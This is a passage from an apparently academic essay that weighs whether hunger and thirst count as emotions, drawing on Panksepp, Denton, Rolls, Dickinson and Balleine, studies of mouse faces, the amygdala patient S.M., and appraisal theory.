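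Barrett and Finlay call their proposals "friendly amendments", and LeDoux's theory is compatible with some of them. LeDoux identifies survival circuits by their function, not by particular movements, and he thought it unlikely that a single circuit handled all defence. But if the brain assembles survival behaviour as flexibly as Barrett and Finlay suggest, "defence" and "feeding" may name jobs the brain does without a separate circuit for each. Hunger and fear would still be alike in the way that matters for the four criteria, because each would prepare the whole animal for one of those jobs.

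## Homeostatic, sensory and emotional affects as separate classes

LeDoux put feeding and defence in one group because both help an animal survive. Jaak Panksepp also traced hunger and fear to circuits deep in the brain, but he classed hunger as a homeostatic affect and fear as an emotional one. If his classes are sound, a defender of the four criteria could admit that hunger meets them all and still explain why it isn't an emotion.

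In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) divides affects into three kinds, all of which he thinks animals consciously feel. Homeostatic affects include hunger and thirst. Sensory affects are the pleasures and displeasures of sensation, such as the sweetness of sugar. Emotional affects arise from seven brain systems, which he names SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF (the distress of separation) and PLAY. He capitalizes the names to distinguish these systems from everyday emotions with similar names.

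### The basis of each class

A homeostatic affect starts with a change inside the body. In Damasio and Carvalho's (2013) account of hunger, the brain detects a deviation such as low blood sugar and responds with salivation, gut movements and a search for food.

A sensory affect starts with a sensation that is pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Solms and Panksepp (2012), in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, argue that sensory affects help to regulate the drives. Thirst shows how closely the two can be connected. Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017), in *From Thirst to Satiety*, scanned thirsty volunteers' brains while giving them small amounts of water until they had had enough. As their thirst fell, they found the water less pleasant, and parts of the cingulate cortex and the insula responded to it less strongly.

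An emotional affect comes from a circuit that produces a coordinated action and the bodily changes that support it. Panksepp identified these circuits mainly by electrical stimulation. Stimulating a particular part of a cat's hypothalamus, for instance, makes the cat hiss, spit and attack. The circuits run from the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, up into the forebrain. They don't depend on the neocortex, since animals that lose it early in life still play. Only a few stimuli activate each circuit at first, and learning adds others. Panksepp thinks that triggers from inside the brain, such as rumination, may be as common as external ones.

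Stimulation can separate emotional states that lead to similar behaviour. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes how Panksepp, in his doctoral research, made rats attack in two ways. One current produced an angry attack on another rat, and the rats worked to turn the current off. Another produced a quiet, predatory bite at a mouse, and the rats worked to turn that current on. Researchers later attributed the predatory attack to the SEEKING system. These rats could control the state itself, unlike the rats that crossed the electrified grid, so the result is better evidence about the valence of anger.

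In Solms and Panksepp's account, an ordinary meal involves all three classes. A homeostatic system detects the lack of food, the emotional system SEEKING sends the animal out to look for some, and the sensory pleasure or displeasure of the taste affects whether the animal keeps eating. An animal uses its emotional systems to satisfy its other affects in the outside world.

### What the classes have in common

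Panksepp holds that affects in all three classes feel good or bad and anticipate events that will help or harm the body, so he doesn't use valence or motivation to separate the classes. Pain makes an animal back away before it injures itself further, much as fear makes it leave before a predator strikes.

Persistence doesn't separate the classes either. Panksepp writes that behaviour and bodily arousal outlast the trigger in natural emotional episodes, but that few researchers have studied this with artificial stimulation. Stimulating a person's periaqueductal grey produces intense feelings that fade soon after the current stops. Panksepp suggests that thoughts normally keep such feelings going. But Chen and colleagues' mice were still eating voraciously half an hour after the light that made them hungry went off. By this measure, artificially induced hunger is more persistent than the artificially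 induced emotions.

Panksepp therefore needs another reason to exclude hunger from the emotional class. In *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory*, Tyng, Amin and colleagues (2017) attribute to him the reason that nobody has mapped homeostatic affects with the kind of electrical stimulation that arouses basic emotional responses. This reason depends partly on the experimental technique, and it is weaker now that researchers can use light to switch on hunger and thirst in mice.

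A defender could reply that attack and flight are *emotional* responses and that eating and drinking are not, but would need a criterion other than the existence of an instinctive action to separate them. *The Affective Core of the Self*, which uses Panksepp's three classes, lists eating, drinking and sexual behaviour among the brain's instinctive action patterns and counts only some of these patterns as emotional.

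### The case for calling hunger an emotion

A. D. Craig and the physiologist Derek Denton both reject the premise that hunger is not an emotion, for different reasons.

Craig (2001), in *The neural representation of the physiological condition of the body*, groups pain with temperature, itch, hunger and thirst as a feeling that signals the state of the body, whereas most investigators had treated it as related to touch. Thin nerve fibres carry signals about the condition of the tissues to the outermost layer of the spinal cord's dorsal horn. The signals then travel to the brainstem and, in primates, through the thalamus to the insula. A second route reaches the cingulate cortex, which Craig associates with the motivation to act. Craig (2003), in *A new view of pain as a homeostatic emotion*, concludes that pain is an emotion because it is both a distinct sensation and a motivation.

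The pathway is a good reason to group pain with hunger and thirst, and so to doubt Panksepp's separation of sensory from homeostatic affects. It is a weaker reason to call the whole group emotions. Anyone who believes in drives already thinks that people feel hunger and that it makes them want to eat, so Craig's definition turns drives into emotions without any new discovery about them. Solms and Panksepp also dispute the importance Craig gives to the insula. They cite a patient who still reported a sense of self and joked with his examiner about brain transplants after a viral infection had destroyed his insula on both sides of the brain.

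*The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness* (Denton, McKinley and colleagues, 2008) uses the term "primordial emotions" for thirst, pain, hunger for food, hunger for air and similar states. Each combines a specific sensation with a compelling intention to do something about it. Severe thirst makes a person intend to drink, not to eat or mate, and it can stop her from thinking about anything else. Denton and colleagues think these states were the first conscious experiences to evolve, because they warned an animal that its life was in immediate danger.

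Denton and colleagues contrast primordial emotions with emotions such as fear and rage, which usually begin with something seen, heard or smelled. They therefore draw the boundary close to where Panksepp does. The dispute over hunger is mostly about whether the word "emotion" should cover both sides of that boundary. Denton and colleagues admit that any classification of emotions is "to an extent arbitrary".

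*Neuroimaging of genesis and satiation of thirst and an interoceptor-driven theory* (Denton, Shade and colleagues, 1999) provides brain imaging evidence on what kind of state thirst is. The researchers made ten men thirsty by infusing strong salt water into their veins. At the peak of thirst, blood flow increased significantly at 13 brain sites and decreased at nine. The affected regions included the insula, the amygdala, the cingulate cortex and the midbrain. The men then rinsed their mouths without swallowing, which reduced their thirst by about a third. Finally, they drank as much as they liked, and their thirst was gone within three minutes.

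Their blood had barely changed by then, because the gut takes longer to absorb much water. One area at the front of the cingulate cortex stayed active after the men rinsed their mouths, but not after they drank. Later scans showed that after drinking, activity fell in the cingulate area but stayed high in the region that senses the blood's concentration. Felt thirst therefore depends on a further brain state, not only on the body's need for water, and drinking can end that state before the need has passed.

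This agrees with the evidence from mice that thirst is a central state, but it doesn't show that thirst is an emotion. Regions such as the insula and the amygdala take part in many states, and brain scans of this kind can miss the small clusters of cells that would best distinguish these states.

Hunger for air is the most emotional of Denton's examples. Volunteers who breathed air with 8% carbon dioxide had increased activity in the insula, amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey, among other regions. This list includes much of the anatomy that Panksepp assigns to emotions. However, someone who feels she is suffocating will probably also be frightened, so the scans can't show whether hunger for air is an emotion or merely causes one. *The Neuroanatomical Correlates of Dyspnea*, a meta-analysis of studies of breathlessness, found consistent activity in the insula and cingulate cortex.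 It also linked the intensity of breathlessness and its emotional quality to different brain regions, so the sensation and the distress may be partly separable.

### Pain and disgust

Pain and disgust make the classes harder to separate. Tyng and colleagues, following Panksepp, list pain as a sensory affect, whereas Craig and Denton group it with hunger. Both choices are reasonable, because a burn on the hand is a sensation with a location and a quality, but it also indicates that the body needs protection and rest.

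Adolphs does not count pain as an emotion. He thinks an emotion must be about something in the environment, and that pain is not. The same requirement applies to hunger and thirst. He also considers pain too undifferentiated, which is why he excludes startle as well, although people can tell burning pain from stinging or aching pain.

The same researchers split differently over disgust. Solms and Panksepp cite it as an example of a sensory affect. Denton and colleagues list it with fear and rage, and Adolphs includes it among the undisputed emotions from which he derived his list of features. They may disagree because disgust has several kinds of trigger. A bitter taste seems a typical cause of a sensory affect, but the smell of rotten meat can make someone recoil before touching it. Classifying disgust by sense organ would put these two reactions in different classes, even if the same brain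 state underlies both.

### The faces of mice

For *Facial expressions of emotion states and their neuronal correlates in mice* (2020), Dolensek, Gehrlach and colleagues filmed the faces of mice during events chosen to produce different emotions. According to a summary by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), they assumed that tail shocks caused pain, sugar solution caused pleasure, bitter quinine caused disgust, and lithium chloride, which makes mice ill, caused malaise. They treated escape as a sign of active fear and freezing as a sign of passive fear.

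Software converted each video frame into a numerical description of its edges and contours. Dolensek and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the event from the mouse's face alone. It was right more than 90% of the time, even across different mice. When they scrambled the timing of the training data, average accuracy fell below 15%. They also averaged the most characteristic frames for each event to make a "prototype" expression that they could compare with other faces.

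According to the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry's *The facial expressions of mice*, thirsty mice looked much more "joyful" when they licked sugar solution than sated mice did. A thirsty mouse gains more from the drink, so its expression seems to reflect the drink's value to the mouse and not just the sweetness. The institute also reports that the researchers could measure the relative strength of the emotions. Dolensek and colleagues also found activity in the insula that correlated with the expressions.

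Adolphs reads the results as evidence of intensity, persistence and generalization. If intensity counts as scalability, these and valence, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant events, cover all four criteria. Yet he doubts that all the states are emotions. He writes that this is "not obvious" for pain and for the responses to bitter and sweet tastes, and accepts only that they share some functional properties with emotions.

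His doubt is reasonable, because the experimenters, not the classifier, named the emotions. They assumed that quinine causes disgust, so high accuracy shows that quinine produces a recognisable face but not which state produces it. But the doubt also strengthens the objection that the criteria are too broad. If a mouse's response to quinine has all four features and still may not be an emotion, the objection applies to sensory affects as well as to drives such as hunger.

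Facial expressions may also reflect something more general than separate emotions. *Cracking the Valence Code*, a later study, used artificial intelligence to track points on mouse faces. It found stable dimensions of valence and arousal, and movement patterns that were consistent within each valence. If a mouse's face mainly shows how good or bad an event is and how arousing it is, it could not indicate whether the mouse is in a sensory or an emotional state.

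Neither study shows whether thirst produces its own facial expression. Dolensek and colleagues used thirst to change how mice responded to a drink and didn't count thirst among the emotions they studied. A more direct test would compare thirsty and sated mice with nothing in their mouths.

### SEEKING and the appetites

SEEKING fits the emotional class least well, because it serves every appetite. *Affect before diagnosis* describes it as an urge to explore, forage and pursue goals whose outcome is uncertain. Tyng and colleagues explain that the same network leads hungry animals to food, thirsty animals to water and cold animals to warmth. They also suggest that it may have evolved as an extension of intense hunger and thirst.

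A defender of the four criteria could therefore reply that hunger seems to meet them only because it activates SEEKING, which is an emotion. On this view, a hungry mouse's lever pressing and exploration are evidence of the emotion, not of the drive. This explains only some of the evidence, because hunger also dulls lasting pain and changes hormone levels, and neither effect is obviously part of a search for food.

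Adolphs would not accept the reply anyway. The core of SEEKING overlaps with the brain's reward system, which runs from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens in the forebrain. He thinks this system is better described as motivational, partly because it generalizes so broadly and produces extremely diverse behaviour. In 2014 he and Anderson treated generalization as a mark of emotion. If too much generalization now counts against calling a state an emotion, the criterion needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, and Adolphs does not say where the upper limit lies.

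Damasio and Carvalho classify exploration, play and care for offspring as drives, although these correspond closely to Panksepp's emotional systems SEEKING, PLAY and CARE.

### A principle or a list

The table shows how three of the classifications treat the same states.

| State | Panksepp | Denton and colleagues | Adolphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and rage | Emotional affect | Emotion triggered by distance senses | Emotion |
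| Hunger and thirst | Homeostatic affect | Primordial emotion | Not an emotion |
| Pain | Sensory affect | Primordial emotion | Not an emotion |
| Disgust | Sensory affect | Emotion triggered by distance senses | Emotion |
| Sexual arousal | Emotional affect | Primordial emotion | Emotion |

Everyone agrees that fear and rage are emotions, but the obvious principles for classifying affects do not settle the other cases. Panksepp cannot classify affects by their trigger, because he allows emotions to start inside the brain. Anatomy gives only a rough guide. In a passage that Denton and colleagues quote, Panksepp pictures the deep brain as concentric rings, with detectors of bodily needs in the middle and emotional systems around them. But the two are adjacent and constantly interact, and the periaqueductal grey helps to control breathing and blood pressure as well as flight. Adolphs thinks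 that emotional behaviour evolved by reusing such homeostatic machinery.

*Clinical Applications of Neuropsychoanalysis* reports a later view that treats all three classes of affect as homeostatic because each expresses a need. This unifies the scheme but puts hunger and fear in the same class again.

The most promising principle is Solms and Panksepp's division of labour, in which homeostatic affects register needs and emotional systems carry out the actions that meet them. An experimenter could look for the neurons that do each job. But fear involves both jobs. In mice, according to Adolphs, cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, accumulate evidence that a predator is approaching, and cells in the periaqueductal grey use that evidence to select freezing or running. Panksepp's scheme counts the whole response to danger as FEAR, but splits the response to a lack of food between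 hunger and SEEKING. If hunger included the search for food, it too would detect a problem and organise action to solve it. The principle therefore separates stages of a response, and Panksepp still needs his list to decide which whole states are emotions.

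## External rewards and punishers as the mark of emotion

Edmund Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines an emotion as a state that occurs when a reward or punisher arrives, ends or fails to arrive. A reward is anything an animal will work for, such as food or a pleasant touch. A punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid, such as pain. The term "reinforcer" covers both. Rolls rejects Panksepp's list of basic emotions in favor of this general rule.

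In his theory, motivation is an animal's state while it is still working for a reward or trying to avoid a punisher. Hunger is his standard example. If he is right, hunger and fear could both meet the four criteria, and a researcher could still tell them apart by what caused them.

### Before, during and after a meal

Rolls holds that hunger sets how rewarding food is. When a monkey has not eaten since the previous day, signals such as an empty stomach and low blood sugar make the sight, smell and taste of food more rewarding. His group found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, that responded to the sight or taste of food only when monkeys were hungry.

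A monkey sees a piece of fruit. The fruit's sweet taste is a primary reinforcer, meaning it is rewarding without any learning. The sight of the fruit has become a secondary reinforcer because it has regularly come before the taste. According to Rolls, seeing the fruit produces an emotional state, perhaps pleasure, that makes the monkey want to reach for it.

If the monkey gets the fruit, the taste brings pleasure too. When someone takes the fruit away, the monkey may be frustrated or angry if it can still try to get it, and sad if it can't. Frustration can also make the monkey try harder, so Rolls counts it as motivating as well as emotional.

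He illustrates the difference between waiting and receiving with an example. If an animal has a probability *p* of getting a drink of juice worth *V*, its motivational state while it waits has the value *pV*, which is 0.5 when *p* = 0.5 and *V* = 1. Afterwards, its emotional state has the value 1 if the juice came and 0 if it didn't. But zero can't represent frustration, because an animal that expected nothing and got nothing would also score zero. Frustration must depend on the difference between the outcome and the expectation, here 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The brain seems to register such disappointments. Rolls's group found other orbitofrontal neurons that respond when an expected reward fails to arrive, but not when a monkey expects something unpleasant.

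The table shows how the scheme extends to punishers.

| What happens | Reward | Punisher |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives, or a learned sign of it does | Happiness | Fear |
| It ends or fails to arrive | Frustration or anger if the animal can act, sadness if it can't | Relief |

Rolls thinks there may be about 100 primary reinforcers, each with its own version of these emotions. Missing out on ice cream, for instance, differs from missing out on a pleasant touch. Some stimuli signal both a reward and a punisher, which allows for states such as guilt.

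One of Rolls's examples of emotion is the fear that someone feels at the sound of a fast-approaching bus. The bus has not hit her, so by his timing rule she should be in a motivational state, trying to avoid a punisher that is still to come. He can reasonably answer that the sound is a secondary punisher that has already arrived, but the sight of fruit works in the same way. Each cue produces an emotion because a learned reinforcer has arrived, and a motivation because the primary reinforcer has not. The rule therefore separates fear from the hunger of an animal with no food in sight, but not from the appetite of an animal that has just seen food.

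Even hunger might count as an emotion if the lack of food is itself a punisher. Betley and colleagues found some support for this in mice, which came to dislike flavours they had tasted while their hunger neurons were active. Rolls replies that relief from hunger is only a weak reward. A tiny taste of food rewards a monkey, a rat or a person, but food delivered straight to the stomach has no measurable rewarding effect until the stomach is almost full. The aversion that Betley and colleagues found was mild, which fits this reply.

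### Why the animal must be able to learn a new action

In *Motivation Explained*, Rolls (2016) counts something as a reward only if an animal can learn an arbitrary action to obtain it, a process psychologists call instrumental learning. One test is whether a rat can learn equally well to raise or lower its tail for food, which would show that the food does not dictate the movement. This definition excludes bacteria that swim towards food, although they seem to work for a reward, because swimming up a chemical gradient is a fixed response.

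His reason for this requirement is partly evolutionary. Genes could specify a response to each important stimulus, as they do when a chick pecks at grain. Specifying goals instead takes less genetic information and leaves the animal free to learn whatever action works. An animal that learns this way needs an internal state that represents the value of the goal. Pavlovian conditioning doesn't require such a state, because when a dog salivates at a bell that has come before food, the sound may trigger salivation directly.

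Rolls excludes habits for a similar reason. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for a food and then eats its fill of that food elsewhere. If it no longer presses the next time it sees the lever, the value of the food was controlling its behaviour. After long practice, the rat may press anyway. Rolls holds that such habits involve little emotion, and that the usual bodily signs, such as a raised heart rate, are weak or missing.

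These exclusions remove much of the standard evidence for emotion in animals, including freezing at a tone that predicts a shock. They also exclude the freezing of Kunwar and colleagues' mice. However, the argument shows only that freezing *can* occur without an intervening state, and Kunwar and colleagues had separate evidence for such a state because their mice passed the perturbation test. Rolls's requirement makes freezing by itself weak evidence of emotion, but it does not imply that a freezing mouse lacks emotion.

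### Instrumental learning is hard to demonstrate

Paul and Mendl describe several ways in which an animal can seem to be acting to get a reward when it is only responding to a sign of one. In autoshaping, a key lights up before food arrives, and a pigeon starts to peck the key as if pecking earned the food, but the peck is a feeding movement directed at the signal. Experimenters can check this by making each peck cancel the food, a procedure called negative automaintenance. Pigeons, rats and dogs have failed to learn to withhold the response in such experiments.

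In Hershberger's "looking-glass" experiment, four-day-old chicks faced a similar problem. They had to walk away from food to reach it. They mostly failed because they could not consistently suppress the impulse to approach food they could see. But this doesn't prove that they could not represent a goal. Someone who flinches from a dentist's drill still wants her tooth fixed, and a chick's impulse to approach might likewise override an action it could otherwise learn.

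Bidirectional tasks avoid the problem by rewarding opposite movements. In one experiment, guinea pigs heard a buzzer and earned a reward by turning their heads, some to the left and others to the right. Both groups learned equally well and switched direction when the experimenters reversed the rule. An inborn response to the buzzer would have favoured one direction. Rats have passed a bidirectional test with levers and chains, but in 2018 Paul and Mendl found surprisingly little evidence for most other species. They considered it unknown which birds, reptiles, fish, amphibians or invertebrates would pass.

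The two insect experiments described earlier can support generalization without meeting Rolls's standard. The response that Bateson and colleagues measured in shaken honeybees, extending the mouthparts towards sugar, is one that Paul and Mendl use as an example of a Pavlovian response. The stressed bumblebees chose between chambers, which is more flexible, but a bee may enter a chamber only because it approaches colours that have signalled sugar.

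### Dickinson and Balleine's stricter proposal

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine think instrumental learning is not enough for emotion, because an animal can learn to repeat a successful action without representing its outcome. They connect emotion with goal-directed learning, in which the animal also learns which reward follows which action.

Paul and Mendl describe a test of this ability. Rats learned to press a lever for one food, such as sugar solution, and to pull a chain for another, such as pellets. The experimenters then made one food aversive by pairing it with injections that made the rats ill. When the rats could use the lever and chain again, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned that food, so they must have learned which food each action produced.

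Dickinson and Balleine suspected that an animal also has to learn how good a reward is in a new bodily state. In 1992 Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then deprived some rats of food and kept the others well fed. During the test, the lever delivered no food, so the rats could not learn the food's new value while pressing. The hungry rats pressed no more than the well-fed rats.

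Another group had eaten one of the new foods while hungry before the test. These rats did adjust their lever pressing to how hungry they were. The rats had to eat the food while hungry to learn that hunger made it worth more effort.

Dickinson and Balleine explain the result with two control systems. The Pavlovian system responds to a change in need immediately, but the goal-directed system does not. When a hungry rat tastes the food, it has a stronger positive reaction than before, and the goal-directed system can use that reaction to update the food's value. They identify the reaction with emotion and call their account Hedonic Interface Theory.

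The theory can also explain Berridge's salt experiment, in which rats wanted salt before they had tasted it in their new condition. The rats were approaching a signal rather than pressing a lever to earn salt, so the Pavlovian system could have produced the change.

Balleine's result is also consistent with Rolls's observation that animals stop working for a food as soon as they have eaten their fill of it, because these animals taste the food as it becomes less appealing.

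Of the proposals so far, this one separates hunger from emotion most clearly. Both groups of hungry rats were in the same motivational state, but only one group had experienced how good the food was in that state. However, the experiment isolates the pleasure of a taste, which Panksepp classes as a sensory affect and Adolphs hesitates to call an emotion, and it provides little evidence about fear. Dickinson and Balleine also suggest that the rats feel the emotion consciously, but a rat could produce the same result by storing an unconscious estimate of how rewarding the food was and using it later.

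This criterion is very demanding in practice. When Paul and Mendl wrote in 2018, no one had replicated these revaluation experiments in any animal except rats.

### Emotions from memory and appetite from a smell

A simpler rule would be that emotions start outside the body and motivations start inside it. In 1969, Dalbir Bindra described this as a common view and argued against it. People can be ashamed of something they said ten years ago, or afraid of a house fire that has never happened, with no reward or punisher present.

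Rolls accepts such cases, writing that recalling a reinforcing event can produce an emotion just as well as an external stimulus can. The same reply can cover imagination, since a person would work to prevent a house fire, and picturing one can affect her much as a warning sign would. He also allows that moods, as in some types of depression, may occur without any external stimulus. These replies are sensible, but they give up the requirement that the cause be outside the body. Although the thing remembered or imagined is still external, an emotion can be about something outside the body without having its cause there.

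Appetite causes the opposite problem. The smell of baking bread can make someone want to eat when she wasn't thinking about food. The simple rule would count her appetite as an emotion because something outside her body triggered it. Bindra concluded from cases like this that motivation depends on external incentives as much as on the state of the body, and that emotion and motivation both arise from the interaction between incentives and bodily state.

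Experiments on satiety support him. In Rolls's studies, monkeys that had eaten all they wanted of one food still reached for another. People who unexpectedly received a different second course found it pleasant and ate more of it. Appetite must therefore depend partly on which food is available, not just on how much energy the body lacks.

Rolls's best reply is to divide the response to the bread into two states. The smell is a learned reward, so the pleasure it brings is an emotion, while the desire to eat is a motivation because the bread has not yet arrived. This is consistent, but a researcher could divide fear of a predator in the same way, into a reaction to the sight of the animal and a desire to escape its bite. Rolls's theory doesn't explain why most people would call the whole response to the predator an emotion but not the whole response to the bread.

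### Panic without an amygdala

Evidence about internal causes comes from S.M., a patient with a rare disease that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to a pet shop, although she had often told them she hated snakes. She held one for more than three minutes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times to touch a larger snake the staff had told her was dangerous. In a haunted house, she led the way, rated her fear at zero throughout and startled one of the actors by poking him in the head.

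She did feel other emotions. Films meant to cause disgust, sadness or happiness had the expected effects, and over three months of random prompts she reported every basic emotion except fear. An earlier study had found normal fear in people with amygdala damage, but Feinstein and colleagues point out that those patients had incomplete damage, mostly on one side.

Rolls's definition fits this part of the case well. He lists snakes among the things that primates find punishing without learning to. S.M. sought them out, so they were not punishers for her, and his theory predicts that she would not fear them.

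Feinstein and colleagues suspected that a threat from inside the body might still frighten S.M. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes their test on her and two other women with similar brain damage. Each took one deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked. They gasped, their heart rates rose sharply and they tried to tear off their masks. S.M., who had not felt terror since adolescence, cried for help.

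Only three of 12 healthy participants panicked. The samples are too small to compare precisely, but the difference between the patients and the healthy participants suggests that the amygdala may normally restrain this kind of panic. The patients also showed no fear beforehand, whereas many healthy participants began to sweat just before they inhaled. This fits the view that the amygdala responds to signs of danger in the surroundings.

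Carbon dioxide acts on the brain as well as the body. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) therefore retested the other two patients, identical twins, with isoproterenol. This drug resembles adrenaline and acts mainly outside the brain, where it makes the heart race and can cause breathlessness. Both twins became more anxious, and one had a panic attack. An infusion of salt water had no such effect. The twin who panicked rated her breathlessness at 10 out of 10, while her sister felt none. Breathlessness may therefore contribute to panic, but one pair of twins is too few to establish this.

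A defender of external causes could reply that this panic is an extreme homeostatic state, like severe thirst, rather than fear. S.M. lacked fear of snakes but still panicked, which gives the reply some support. But the patients reported a fear of dying and tried to escape. Feinstein and colleagues had also argued that S.M. still had the brainstem and hypothalamic circuits that organise a fear response, and that her injury had cut them off from what she saw and heard. If so, carbon dioxide could have produced fear by another route. The panic also comes in degrees. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, healthy volunteers reported more fear and discomfort as the concentration rose.

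Rolls has a better reply, because his definition doesn't depend on where a punisher acts. People will work to escape the gas, so it is a punisher, and the panic it causes is an emotion. His 2016 list of primary reinforcers includes breathing as a reward. But the same reasoning should make thirst an emotion, although Rolls classes it as a motivational state. Animals will work to quiet their thirst neurons, so a lack of water seems to be a punisher too.

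## Being about something: objects, appraisal and longer lists of features

Rolls cannot use thirst's causes to exclude it from the emotions, because a lack of water works as a punisher. A defender of the four criteria could instead consider what a state is about. People are afraid of something, such as a dog or an exam, and philosophers call this property object-directedness. Hunger and thirst seem to lack it, or at least to be about nothing outside the body. In 2026 Adolphs gave this as his reason for not counting them as emotions.

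### Causes and objects

The object of an emotion is not always its cause. *Emotions without objects* (Shargel, 2014) discusses an example in which rumours of an elephant's escape from the zoo make someone afraid of the elephant, which she has not encountered. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made a similar point in 1963 about fears for the future, since an event that hasn't happened yet can't cause the fear. The object doesn't have to exist either. Adolphs observes that a person can be afraid while dreaming or hallucinating.

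Kenny also distinguished two kinds of object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), the particular object is whatever the emotion is about, and the formal object is the property that a person implicitly attributes to it by having that emotion. If a walker is afraid of a growling dog, the dog is the particular object and danger is the formal object. A book chapter, *The objects of emotions* (2009), adds that the formal object limits what the particular object can be. For example, a person can fear a kitten only if she takes it to be dangerous in some way.

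The formal object also provides a standard for judging the emotion. Fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is likely to bite, but not if it is harmless. That is why it makes sense to ask someone to justify her fear but not her backache.

Hunger is harder to classify than backache. A parent may tell a child, "You can't be hungry, you've just had dinner," as if hunger were a mistake when the body has enough food. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that an emotion represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so the perception of a racing heart can represent danger. By the same reasoning, hunger should represent a shortage of energy, which would give it a formal object too. The well-fed mice that ate voraciously after light had stimulated their hunger neurons would then have been mistaken, much as someone who fears a harmless dog is.

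### Appraisal of a growling dog

Psychologists approach the same question through appraisal, an evaluation of what a situation means for the individual's goals or welfare. Magda Arnold introduced the idea in 1960 to explain how emotions start. One event can produce different emotions in different people, so the event alone can't explain the emotion.

Richard Lazarus gave each emotion a "core relational theme", such as danger for fear, a slight for anger and a loss for sadness. Philosophers often treat these themes as formal objects. Lazarus also listed six things that a person evaluates: whether an event matters to her goals, whether it helps or hinders them, how it involves her sense of herself, who deserves blame or credit, whether she can cope, and what she expects to happen next. For example, a person feels guilty when an event matters to her goals and hinders them, involves a moral wrong,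 and is her own fault. She can feel guilty whether or not she thinks she can cope, and whatever she expects to happen next.

Klaus Scherer divided appraisal into 16 checks, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups into four classes. The table applies these classes to a walker who meets a dog and an office worker who misses lunch.

| Class of check | Growling dog | Missed lunch |
|---|---|---|
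| Relevance | The dog is close and facing her | She has eaten nothing since breakfast |
| Consequences | It may bite her | She will struggle to concentrate |
| Ability to cope | She can't outrun it | A shop next door sells sandwiches |
| Social and moral norms | Its owner should have kept it on a lead | Her manager let a meeting overrun |

These evaluations continue as the situation develops. Anderson and Adolphs compare the process to the layers of flavour that a connoisseur notices in a good wine. The walker might be afraid when she hears the growl, relieved when she notices a fence, and angry when she sees that the owner has left the gate open.

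Different answers in the right-hand column would also produce different emotions. The office worker may worry if the shop is closed, or resent her manager if the meeting was pointless. But she is hungry in every version. Hunger depends much less than fear or anger on how a person interprets her situation, which is a good reason to separate it from emotion.

The evidence for appraisal theory is weaker than the example may suggest. Much of it consists of people's reports, and critics object that these may reveal what people think would make an emotion appropriate rather than what causes it. Better evidence is hard to get because, as *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* explains, asking people about their appraisals during an emotion would change the emotion. The study instead used typical appraisals that other researchers had derived from the meanings of 24 emotion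 words in 28 languages. Such data are good evidence of what people mean by a word like "fear", but not of how the emotion starts.

Scherer's own definition doesn't exclude hunger either. He defines an emotion as a set of coordinated changes in response to an "external or internal stimulus event" that matters to the organism's major concerns. A fall in blood sugar is an internal event that matters to those concerns.

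### When appraisal is only detection

An animal can't describe its appraisals, so researchers must infer them from behaviour. In *The Neuroscience of Emotion*, Adolphs and Anderson (2018) ask what shared feature of a charging tiger and a diving hawk could make an animal fear both. Part of their answer comes from an experiment in which Yilmaz and Meister showed mice a dark, expanding disc on an overhead screen. A mouse near its nest ran inside, while one too far away froze.

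Adolphs and Anderson call the response to the disc an error in the sense that it does the mouse no good in the laboratory. The mouse's visual circuits evolved to detect birds of prey, not shapes on a monitor. Philosophers could describe the same error by saying that the formal object of fear is danger, and the disc isn't dangerous.

However, a simple machine could do what the mouse does with one detector for expanding shadows, another for the distance to the nest, and a rule for combining them. The mouse's brain may not be much more complicated in this respect. In the midbrain circuit that selects freezing or running, cells build up a signal when shapes loom or sounds get louder, and a strong enough signal triggers the response. The signal represents threat fairly abstractly because it combines sight and hearing, but calling this process "appraisal" adds little to the description.

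In a comment on Adolphs and Andler's article, Scarantino distinguishes primitive appraisals, which match patterns, from appraisals that depend on language. He suggests that scientists may need separate theories for the emotions that each kind produces. Neither kind of appraisal distinguishes fear from hunger in animals. If matching a pattern is enough, hunger also involves appraisal, because hunger neurons respond to the hormones of an underfed body. If appraisal requires language, mice have no emotions, including fear.

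A standard between these two would require an animal to respond differently to the same stimulus when that stimulus comes to mean something different to it. The mouse meets this standard by taking account of its nest. The rats in Berridge's salt experiment also meet it, because they stopped shrinking from the lever that signalled salt once their bodies needed salt. An appetite can therefore involve an appraisal as sophisticated as the mouse's.

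### The longer lists

In 2018 Adolphs and Anderson added three properties to their original four. Global coordination means that an emotion engages the whole organism. Automaticity means that an emotion takes priority over deliberation in guiding behaviour, so a person needs effort to control it. Social communication means that other animals can predict what an individual will do from its expression of the emotion.

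They considered some of these properties more important than others. They thought of valence as a "building block", like a car's wheels, and of social communication as an optional "feature", like air conditioning. Adolphs and Andler produced a similar list the same year, which included appraisal, and expected an emotion to show most of the properties on it but not necessarily all.

Adolphs and Anderson thought the properties they listed set emotions apart from "most other states", though they did not object to classifying some of the same states as drives or motivations when that was useful. Hunger has most of the additional properties. Like thirst, it is globally coordinated, since it affects much of the brain and body. It can also be communicative, as when a hungry baby cries and its parents respond.

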